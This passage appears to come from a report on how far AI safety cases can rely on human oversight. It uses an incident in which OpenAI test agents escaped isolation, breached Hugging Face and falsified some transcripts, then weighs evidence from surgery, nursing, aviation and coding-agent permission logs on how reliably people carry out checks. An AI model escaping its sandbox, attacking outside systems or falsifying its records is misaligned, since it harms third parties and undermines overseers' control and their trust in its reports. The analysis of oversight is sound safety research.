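A safety case for OpenAI's products would not have covered these tests, which were a different use in a different setting. It would rely on the classifiers and auto-review, and might also rely on a human step, the customer who sees a request for confirmation and refuses. ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents with no customer watching. Most of the agents in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson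 and Ford, 2026) puts that model's share at 95%. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial but ran with reduced safeguards in these tests.

The tests therefore needed their own safety case, which would have depended more on the on-call staff because the automated safeguards were missing. Someone would have had to specify who reads alerts from the research network, when they must stop the tests and who may approve a restart.

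The later experiments also don't show that the product safeguards would have been enough. As a rough estimate, a hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and METR found that a single agent had started the main message board.

### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its post the same day that they "should have". Both sentences mention the benefit of hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quoted the milder "could have" wording.

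"Should have" implies that the company failed to meet a standard, while "could have" means only that the information was available. In the same passage of the post, OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

Neither document specifies the standard. If a written rule in May required the team to escalate what it saw, the team departed from the procedure. If no such rule existed, the team may have followed the procedure exactly, and the procedure was at fault. OpenAI's plan to define which behaviours require escalation, and who may pause a run, suggests that the procedure was at least partly at fault. Staff departing from a procedure and the procedure being faulty are different defeaters for a safety case, and evidence that staff follow the rules addresses only the first.

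OpenAI also did not say that an earlier response would have prevented the breach, although The Next Web's headline gives that impression. The company responded on 5 July, six days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, but the response failed.

### The employees' warnings

A month later, an even earlier opportunity came to light. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. In a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security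 protocols.

If this account is right, staff judged the danger correctly but lacked the authority to act on it. They took their concern to people who had that authority, and those people put the schedule first. The warning also matches OpenAI's later acknowledgment that its reasoning monitors were absent from the evaluations.

The emails are not public, so outsiders can't tell how specific they were. A message that named the unmonitored tests would be much stronger evidence than one expressing general unease, which executives at a large AI company may receive every week. According to a Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a spokesman replied that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously and has dedicated internal channels for reporting them. Having such channels does not answer the employees' complaint, which was about what happened after they had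 reached the right people.

Staff also have to be willing to speak up. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, October 2026) reported that three dismissed workers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputes this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Whichever side is right, colleagues who believe the three workers may keep their own doubts to themselves. Anyone making a safety case that relies on employees to report strange behaviour would need to find out what those employees think will happen if they do.

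Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, predicts that the newspaper's headline will be "Exhibit One" if anyone sues OpenAI. Companies that write about their own failures know that such accounts can be used against them in court. Outside lawyers took part in OpenAI's response to the incident. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to prefer the phrase "could have", though nothing shows that the lawyers influenced the wording.

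### What the outside investigators did not examine

METR and Redwood's investigation provides, to a considerable extent, an independent check on OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

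The investigation provides almost no check on the human decisions. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sighting in May and the alert of 19 July. The decisions of 27 June, 5 July and 7 July fall inside the period, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and they record what agents did, not what engineers said to one another. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and their task did not include checking its claims.

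OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and decided rests on the company's own word. OpenAI presents the technical report as an account of technical lessons and says it is still reviewing how staff detect and respond to such incidents. To check the account, an investigator would have to interview the people on call on 27 June and read their messages to each other from that day.

The findings about agents have limits too. METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Jackson and Ford add that the investigators could not use the research model behind most of the activity, and that OpenAI chose both the investigators and what they saw. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says that no important information was lost except where it notes otherwise. METR admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators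 affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Even so, anyone reconstructing an incident from an agent's transcript should compare the transcript with a record the agent could not edit.

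### Two shorter cases

In 2025 xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process for changes to the prompt of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that govern Grok's answers. People noticed because Grok began bringing up South African politics in replies to unrelated posts. The review process had not been enough to stop an unreviewed change from reaching the live product. If the effect had been less obvious, the change might have stayed in place for much longer. xAI did not say whether anyone had bypassed the review before.

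OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in 2024 raises a different problem, which is that a review's outcome may not matter. According to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, members of the safety team felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a party celebrating the model. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* takes its title from a remark by someone close to the company.

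The sources were anonymous, and the staff did run tests. But approval of a release is supposed to depend on the test results. If the company has already set the date and sent out invitations, a manager can refuse only by cancelling a launch that everyone expects. Records of the completed tests would not show whether a manager could realistically have refused.

### Missing successes and hindsight

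These incidents show that particular human steps can fail. Without new evidence, OpenAI could not now claim that its on-call staff will stop a run when they learn that supposedly isolated agents are communicating. One incident does not show how often such a step fails, though, because nobody has published how many times it worked.

If twenty evaluations in a year went dangerously wrong and staff stopped nineteen in time, their failure rate would be 5%. If only two went wrong and staff stopped one, it would be 50%. In both cases, the public would probably see only a long report on the one that staff failed to stop, because companies have little reason to write publicly about a run that an engineer stopped before it did harm.

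The sequence of failures is slightly more informative. If the responses in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July each had an independent 90% chance of ending the danger, all three would fail only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). At 50% each, all three would fail one time in eight. The incident is therefore evidence against a high success rate, but weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests. Investigators looked at this sequence because all three responses had failed, and a company that faced a thousand such situations would expect one like it even at 90%. The responses were also not independent, since the leaders on 5 July did not know what the earlier teams knew.

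Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. This makes it harder to treat the breach as unique to OpenAI, but it adds only more failures, with no successes to compare them with.

Incident accounts also emerge slowly. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Two weeks later, its researchers revealed that agents had broken into the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses Two Months Before* (2026) traced the first probing of Hugging Face's site to May. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents using other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, but the company says it has no evidence connecting this to the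 July breach. The employees' emails came out at the end of September. A reviewer assessing the staff's conduct in July would have had much less information.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened, also distorts the evidence. The table above groups five moments because they turned out to matter. The people on call in June saw one alert, about a test that was supposed to involve hacking, among an unknown number of others that week. The Next Web writes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. One team had seen disallowed internet access, but it is much less clear that anyone who could have stopped the training understood what was happening.

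Part of the criticism holds even if the outcome is ignored. Isolation was the main protection in these tests, and on 27 June the staff knew that the agents were getting around it. That gave them a reason to stop the run, whether or not they could foresee an attack on another company. The sighting in May is harder to judge because OpenAI has published little about what the team saw.

Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. The company says its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But for its review of the incident, OpenAI used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors share those improvements, their success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. Staff would also have had to respond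 to the page better than they did to the alert of 27 June.

Evidence from before the outcome is more useful for judging what people could have known. The two employees wrote their emails before the breach, so hindsight cannot have influenced what they said, though it probably influenced which emails reporters looked for. An investigator could also show the June alert, mixed in with harmless ones, to engineers who don't know what happened later.

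## Observation and logs: how written checks are carried out in hospitals, aircraft and coding tools

Incident reports rarely record the times a check worked, so to learn how often people carry out a check, researchers have to count what people do on ordinary days. They have done this in hospitals and cockpits, either by watching people work or by reading equipment logs. Companies that sell coding agents now hold similar records of what users do when an agent asks for permission.

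### Checklists in the operating theatre

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items for a surgical team to go through together. A 2009 study reported that after hospitals introduced it, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Thousands of hospitals adopted it. From July 2010, Ontario, Canada, made its hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist.

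*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compares about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced a checklist. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

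Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98% after that. For these figures, a coordinator at the hospital, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether a team had completed the checklist.

Urbach and colleagues consider whether the checklist does little in ordinary hospitals or many teams recorded it without doing it properly, but they can't tell which because nobody was watching the teams. They cite a pooled estimate from earlier studies in which checklists cut the risk of death by 43%. A rough calculation can assume that the checklist has this benefit whenever a team completes it and does nothing otherwise. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in deaths to a 3% rise. If Ontario's teams had completed the checklist in 98% of operations, deaths should have fallen by about 42%, which is well outside that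 range. If they had completed it in only 39%, the share that researchers found in one Dutch hospital after the checklist became mandatory there, deaths should have fallen by about 17% (0.39 × 0.43), which is within the range.

*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy and colleagues, 2012) found that recorded completion of checklists far exceeded what observers saw. Hospitals in Colorado reported that checklists were standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that they were used inconsistently. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, therefore had trained observers record each item in ten hospitals. After 854 observations, they judged compliance suboptimal and found differences between surgical specialties. In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical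 Safety Checklists*, several staff described checklists that were marked complete even though the team had not gone through them.

The weakness of these records is that each entry is a person's statement that a check took place. In Ontario, hospitals reported their own compliance rates, which were published. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, and The Hospitalist ran a piece under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. When an engineer at an AI company closes an alert by clicking "reviewed", the log records the same kind of statement.

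### Two nurses and one check

Hospitals often require two nurses to verify the patient and the drug before one of them gives a high-risk medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, points out that these checks can differ greatly in practice. The second nurse may work everything out independently, or she may already know what the first nurse concluded and confirm it, which is called a "primed" check. Both kinds leave the same two signatures. Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital, distinguished between the two kinds of check, and found that independent checks were rare.

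There is little evidence that a second nurse's check prevents errors. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is 29% fewer, but the comparison's researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a systematic review found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies in the review had not defined or investigated whether the nurses checked independently, so a poor result could again mean either that the check doesn't work or that nurses didn't do it properly.

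Simulations let researchers see how double-checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff made 29 errors in ordering or preparing a drug that a double-check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. Nurses checked the incorrect step but missed the error in 14 of these cases, and apparently skipped that step in the other 15. The paperwork would not have shown which kind of failure had occurred. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, staff performed a median of only one of the seven items in a double-check.

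Anthropic's rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights has the same weakness. Two names in a log would not show whether the second person examined the request or relied on the first person's judgment.

### What observers found on the wards

*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) reports on the ECLIPSE study, which examined 2,008 infusions of drugs and fluids into the veins of 1,326 patients. The study covered 16 NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. At each trust, two local staff, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, went round the wards and compared every running infusion with the prescription and the trust's policy. They asked the ward nurses about anything that did not match.

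Lyons and colleagues found a "discrepancy" in 53.0% of infusions and an "error" in 11.5%. They sorted deviations by their potential to harm the patient and called only the more serious ones errors. Only 23 of the errors, affecting 1.1% of infusions, were potentially harmful, and the team judged none likely to prolong a hospital stay or cause lasting harm.

Discrepancies affected 13.5% of infusions at one trust and 100% at another, and much of the difference came from the trusts' rules. Furniss, Lyons and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, describe a trust where all 161 infusions broke procedure. Its policy required staff to label every line with the time and date they connected it, and nobody did. Eight other trusts had no trust-wide rule about labelling lines, so an unlabelled line there would rarely have broken procedure.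 At a further trust, the observers learned only near the end of the study that a policy on a different subject contained a labelling rule, although the researchers had asked them to read the relevant policies beforehand.

A compliance rate depends on what the procedure requires as well as on how staff behave. If one AI company requires a written comment on every alert and another requires only a click, the first will probably record more departures from procedure, even if its engineers read the alerts more carefully. An auditor comparing the two rates would need to read both procedures.

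### A check that left a trace

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream G-IV business jet overran a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had forgotten to release the gust lock, which holds the elevator, ailerons and rudder still while the aircraft stands on the ground. Moving the controls through their full range before take-off would have revealed the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM* reports that the pilots had not made this check in full before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs in the aircraft.

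The investigators knew this from flight data stored by an onboard recorder. Unlike a tick on a checklist, this record was produced by the act itself, so it would show a full rudder movement only if the pilot had made one.

The recorder also showed how the habit developed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists two complete checks and 16 partial ones in 176 take-offs, the last of which ended in the crash. The crew made eight of these checks, including both complete ones, in the first 14 take-offs, and only ten in the next 162. This looks like the drift that Dekker described. An auditor who watched only the first few flights would have seen a crew that checked its controls more often than not.

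The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out whether other crews did the same. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) analysed recorded data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. A valid check had to move the control surface fully in both directions. The analysts set the threshold for "fully" based on each surface's rigging tolerances and the accuracy of its sensors. Crews made only a partial check before 15.62% of flights and no valid check at all before 2.03%.

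The Bedford crew's record was far worse than average, but other crews also omitted the check. After news of the crash, the share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80% to 1.47%, but it had risen to 2.03% by the end of 2015. The overall rate of incomplete checks was 17.66% before the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months after it. These figures give little support to a safety case that relies on staff becoming more careful after a publicised failure.

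The true rate across business aviation may be higher, because the data came from operators with a flight data monitoring programme. NBAA says only 1% of operators had one, and those operators probably take procedures most seriously.

NBAA blames complacency and a lack of procedural discipline, which goes beyond its evidence. The recorders stored movements, which don't show whether a pilot forgot, was in a hurry or understood the requirement differently. NBAA itself noticed that manufacturers describe the check in different ways. It also couldn't ask the pilots, because operators share these data on condition of anonymity, as the magazine Flying explains.

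#### Observers in the cockpit

In a Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary scheduled airline flights and write down what makes the flight difficult (bad weather, a late change of runway, a faulty instrument), what mistakes the crew make and how the crew deal with both. These notes can help explain events that a flight recorder only counts.

Pilots also fly with examiners, who can fail them, so they have a strong reason to follow procedures on those flights. The audit tries to remove that reason. Management and the pilots' representatives agree beforehand that nobody will punish a pilot for anything an observer sees. Crews may refuse an observer. The notes identify neither the pilots nor the flight, and the airline gets only the combined results. Before anyone analyses the notes, people who know the airline's procedures remove any recorded "errors"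 that did not depart from them. The results then go back to the pilots, who can see that the airline kept its promise.

The airline gets this candour by giving up the chance to discipline a pilot whose flying alarmed an observer. An AI company would face the same trade-off if it wanted to see how its on-call engineers treat the fortieth alert of a shift. Without a firm promise that they won't be disciplined for what an observer sees, engineers who fear for their jobs would have little reason to work normally in front of one.

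### Permission prompts in coding tools

An agent's request for permission also leaves a record, because the user has to respond before the agent can continue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users of its coding agent accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that the figure had risen to 97% by August. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve prompts reflexively, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

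The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful. If ten of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a careful user might refuse all ten, along with 290 harmless ones because she wants the agent to do something else. A careless user might refuse 300 harmless requests for the same reason and approve all ten dangerous ones. Both would have approved 97% of requests. When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often users disagree with the agent about ordinary work.

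To support its reading, Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users are evidently able to refuse, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, which has nothing to do with safety. It would be more useful to know how long users looked at each request before approving it, since nobody can read a twenty-line command in half a second, but neither post gives these times.

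Anthropic's August post also made the case for a product. It announced that "auto mode", in which a classifier judges the agent's actions, would replace manual approval as the default for most individual and team customers. Evidence that people approve carelessly helped justify the change.

#### What users say about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is true, a user could approve hundreds of file reads, stop at the one deletion, and still provide a useful check while approving more than 99% of requests.

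Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets such as passwords and 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. So a safety case would need separate evidence that engineers review code well and that they check what an agent does while writing it.

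Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. The survey cannot show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives a developer little reason to expect that a training course on agent risks will, by itself, make staff read the prompts.

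Both surveys recorded what people said about their work, which Shorrock calls "work as disclosed". People may not know how carefully they read, and some may not care how they answer. Wu and colleagues received 583 responses, some from people paid $6, and discarded 380, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

#### From approving to interrupting

Usage logs don't depend on self-reports. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to around 9%.

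Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention at the time, but most interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of reasons does not include the agent being about to do something harmful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People who watch for wrong answers may also catch dangerous acts, but neither dataset shows how often they do.

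The rise might partly reflect who stays. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting, or more demanding, from the start.

Approval figures, including the 97%, also cover only the permission prompts that users had left on. In Anthropic's August data, 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some time bypassed them or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

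These are mostly Anthropic's customers, while safety cases for internal deployment depend on the developer's own staff. Anthropic has published a little data on its employees. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times they intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction or because they were watching less closely, and the log would look the same in either case. By August 2026, auto mode was the default for all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. A safety case that still credited employees with approving commands would rely on a human step that the default setting had removed.

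### When breaking the rule is safer

All of these studies count departures from a rule. Resilience engineers object to treating that count as a measure of danger, an argument that Lyons and colleagues take up under the name Safety II. On this view, people adjust their work to fill the gap between written rules and real conditions, and the adjustments usually succeed. Managers who enforce the rule to the letter may therefore suppress the behaviour that was keeping patients safe.

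Some of the ECLIPSE observations fit this well. When no doctor was available, nurses gave patients fluids that nobody had yet prescribed. They ran infusions more slowly than prescribed to keep the line open for the next one. In several cases they recognised that a prescription was inaccurate and gave a corrected version without waiting for a new order. All of these count as deviations, but following the rule would probably have been worse for the patient.

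The study's numbers support the argument less than they appear to. More than half of infusions had a discrepancy and few patients were at risk, but Lyons and colleagues defined discrepancies by their low potential for harm, so the definition already implies that most would be harmless. They also found no relationship between a trust's discrepancy rate and its error rate, as one would expect if strict compliance did little for safety. But the study covered only 16 trusts, each with its own rules and observers. With 16 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

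One of the nurses' corrections went wrong. A doctor had prescribed an antibiotic to run over three hours because the patient's kidneys were working poorly. Nurses usually give this drug over three to five minutes, so they assumed the three hours was a mistake and gave it the usual way. The explanation was in the patient's notes, which they had not read. The nurses saw this as the same kind of act as their successful corrections. A phone call to the doctor would have shown which corrections were right, and the rule about getting the order changed first exists to force that call.

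Other departures remove a barrier. The Bedford pilots stopped doing the control check without replacing it with something better suited to the situation, which made no difference on days when the lock was off. People who skip one barrier often rely on another without knowing whether it works. Gulfstream's second barrier, a mechanical interlock, was supposed to limit the throttle levers to 6 degrees of movement with the lock on. When investigators tested nine other aircraft, the levers moved three to four times as far.

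The most serious case in ECLIPSE may be similar. A patient received an antibiotic too fast and at twice the proper concentration, and developed pain and red lumps along the arm. Nobody had signed for the required double-check. Someone may have checked without signing, but a second nurse who read the bag might have noticed the wrong concentration.

Departing from a written rule is easier to defend when the departure still serves the rule's purpose and the person would soon notice if it failed. A nurse who slows an infusion can see whether the line stays open. An engineer who telephones the security lead instead of filling in the escalation form has still escalated the problem. An engineer who mutes a channel of false alarms makes her day more manageable, but she has put nothing in its place and may not learn of the mistake until a real alarm arrives.

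Permission settings in coding tools can hide this difference from the person who changes them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python. That sounds narrow, but Anthropic points out that it is in practice much the same as allowing any command, because a script can do almost anything. Users who only wanted fewer interruptions may therefore have removed the barrier without realizing it.

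### Observers against logs

People behave differently when someone is watching, which researchers call reactivity or the Hawthorne effect. Urbach and colleagues suggest that this effect may explain why surgical checklists looked so effective in studies where hospitals knew about the research. To limit it, ECLIPSE used local staff as observers, kept the dates quiet and examined the infusions without watching the nurses set them up. However, local observers may have missed bad habits they shared, and the researchers did not measure whether different observers would have classified the same infusion the same way.

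Equipment that records in the background disturbs people less, at least until the record has consequences for them. If a company ranks its engineers by the share of alerts they open within fifteen minutes, they can open every alert on time without reading any. A log is more trustworthy when nobody's bonus depends on it, or when people can't create the record without doing the work, as with the aircraft's controls.

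Observers can also ask questions. In one ECLIPSE ward, a patient prescribed 675 mg of paracetamol was receiving it from a 1,000 mg bottle. The nurse explained that she had removed the excess before connecting the bottle. Comparing the bottle with the prescription in a log would have shown an error. However, the observers had to take the nurse's word, because she had not labelled the bottle.

Logs don't always show whether a person checked an agent's work. Anthropic warns that an agent which appears to act alone may have a human reviewer later in the customer's process, outside Anthropic's data. The company also used Claude to judge from the logs whether a person was involved in an action, and found that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. Its estimate that 73% of actions through its developer interface had a human in the loop is therefore an upper limit. Many agents may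 also have no log to check, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Observation, however, costs more than logging. ECLIPSE needed two trained people at each trust for about a day in each clinical area, and they normally worked on weekdays. An AI company that copied this schedule would not see how engineers respond to alerts at two in the morning. A log covers every shift at almost no cost, but the company usually controls it. In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford studied roughly 250,000 conversations with its models through a privacy-protecting tool. The same arrangement could let outsiders study how a developer's own staff handle alerts.

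Logs and observation work best in sequence. A log of every alert could show that reviews after midnight take a quarter of the usual time. An observer could then sit with the night shift and find out whether the engineers are skipping steps, have fewer alerts worth reading, or have found a better way to do the job.

Logs have the biggest advantage over observation when events are rare. If one infusion in 10,000 went disastrously wrong, a study the size of ECLIPSE would have an 82% chance of including no such cases, while a record as large as NBAA's would contain about 14. But even a complete log can only show how people responded to things that happened. If no agent at a company has attempted serious sabotage, the company's logs contain no examples of engineers catching or missing it.

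## Experiments and planted tests: how well people catch rare problems

Experimenters who plant a fault can count how often people miss it. A log can show that an engineer spent four minutes on an alert, but only a test with a known answer can show whether she would have recognised an attack. Psychologists have run such tests since the 1940s and have found that people are more likely to miss a problem when problems are rare, when they have been watching for a long time, and when a machine has already suggested an answer. Staff who check the work of AI agents often face all three conditions at once.

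### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people a simulated baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Detection rates fall even further when targets appear less than 1% of the time. Players of a game about spotting illegal items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found a logarithmic relationship, so detection fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that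 trained radiologists and airport screeners are also more likely to miss rare targets.

People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

Serious sabotage by an AI agent should be far rarer than the targets in these experiments, and Anthropic reported finding none in real use. A safety case should not reuse the 30% figure, because reading an agent's transcript takes minutes rather than the seconds needed to spot a gun in a picture. But a developer that tested its reviewers on a batch in which half the sessions were bad would probably overestimate how often they would catch sabotage in real use.

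### Long watches

In 1948, Norman Mackworth found that people on a long watch detected fewer signals after the first half hour, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance helped. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, so a safety case should give little credit to a memo that reminds staff to stay alert.

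A more recent experiment, reported in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, compared frequent and rare targets over a series of short blocks. With 16 targets in a block, people improved with practice, and their miss rate fell from 29% to about 17%. With two targets in a block, the miss rate rose from 40% to as much as 76%. Two targets are too few to give a reliable miss rate for any one block, but the rates in the two conditions clearly moved in opposite directions.

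An engineer who watches an agent work for hours is in much the same position as Mackworth's subjects. Anthropic reports that its experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, which is closer to this kind of task. Someone who opens separate alerts from a queue gets more variety, but a long queue of false alarms may be nearly as dull.

### When a machine has already given an answer

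Automation bias is the habit of accepting what a machine suggests. The clearest estimate of it in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

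A real product would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so readers would have fewer mistakes to catch. But the research on rare targets gives no reason to think readers would catch a larger share of those mistakes.

Physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the average on the flawed ones was about 62%. Only about 70%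 of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

AI advice can improve a person's average accuracy and still make them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting radiographs, feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong (9.6 points among students). On the overall figures, feedback would improve average accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than about three-quarters of the time. But a safety case that relies on a human reviewer usually depends on that person catching the AI's mistakes, and those are the cases where feedback lowered accuracy.

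People do not always defer to machines. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined mammograms that a second reader checked after an AI or a human had given a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A developer therefore can't assume any particular level of automation bias among its own reviewers, who may trust the monitor too much or have learned to ignore it.

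### Reviewing AI-written code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a defect that the automatic checks caught, and in the remaining two it contained a "silent" defect that they missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%) and missed the other 43. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

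In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Most participants did check something. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 43 misses:

| What the participant did | Misses |
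|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
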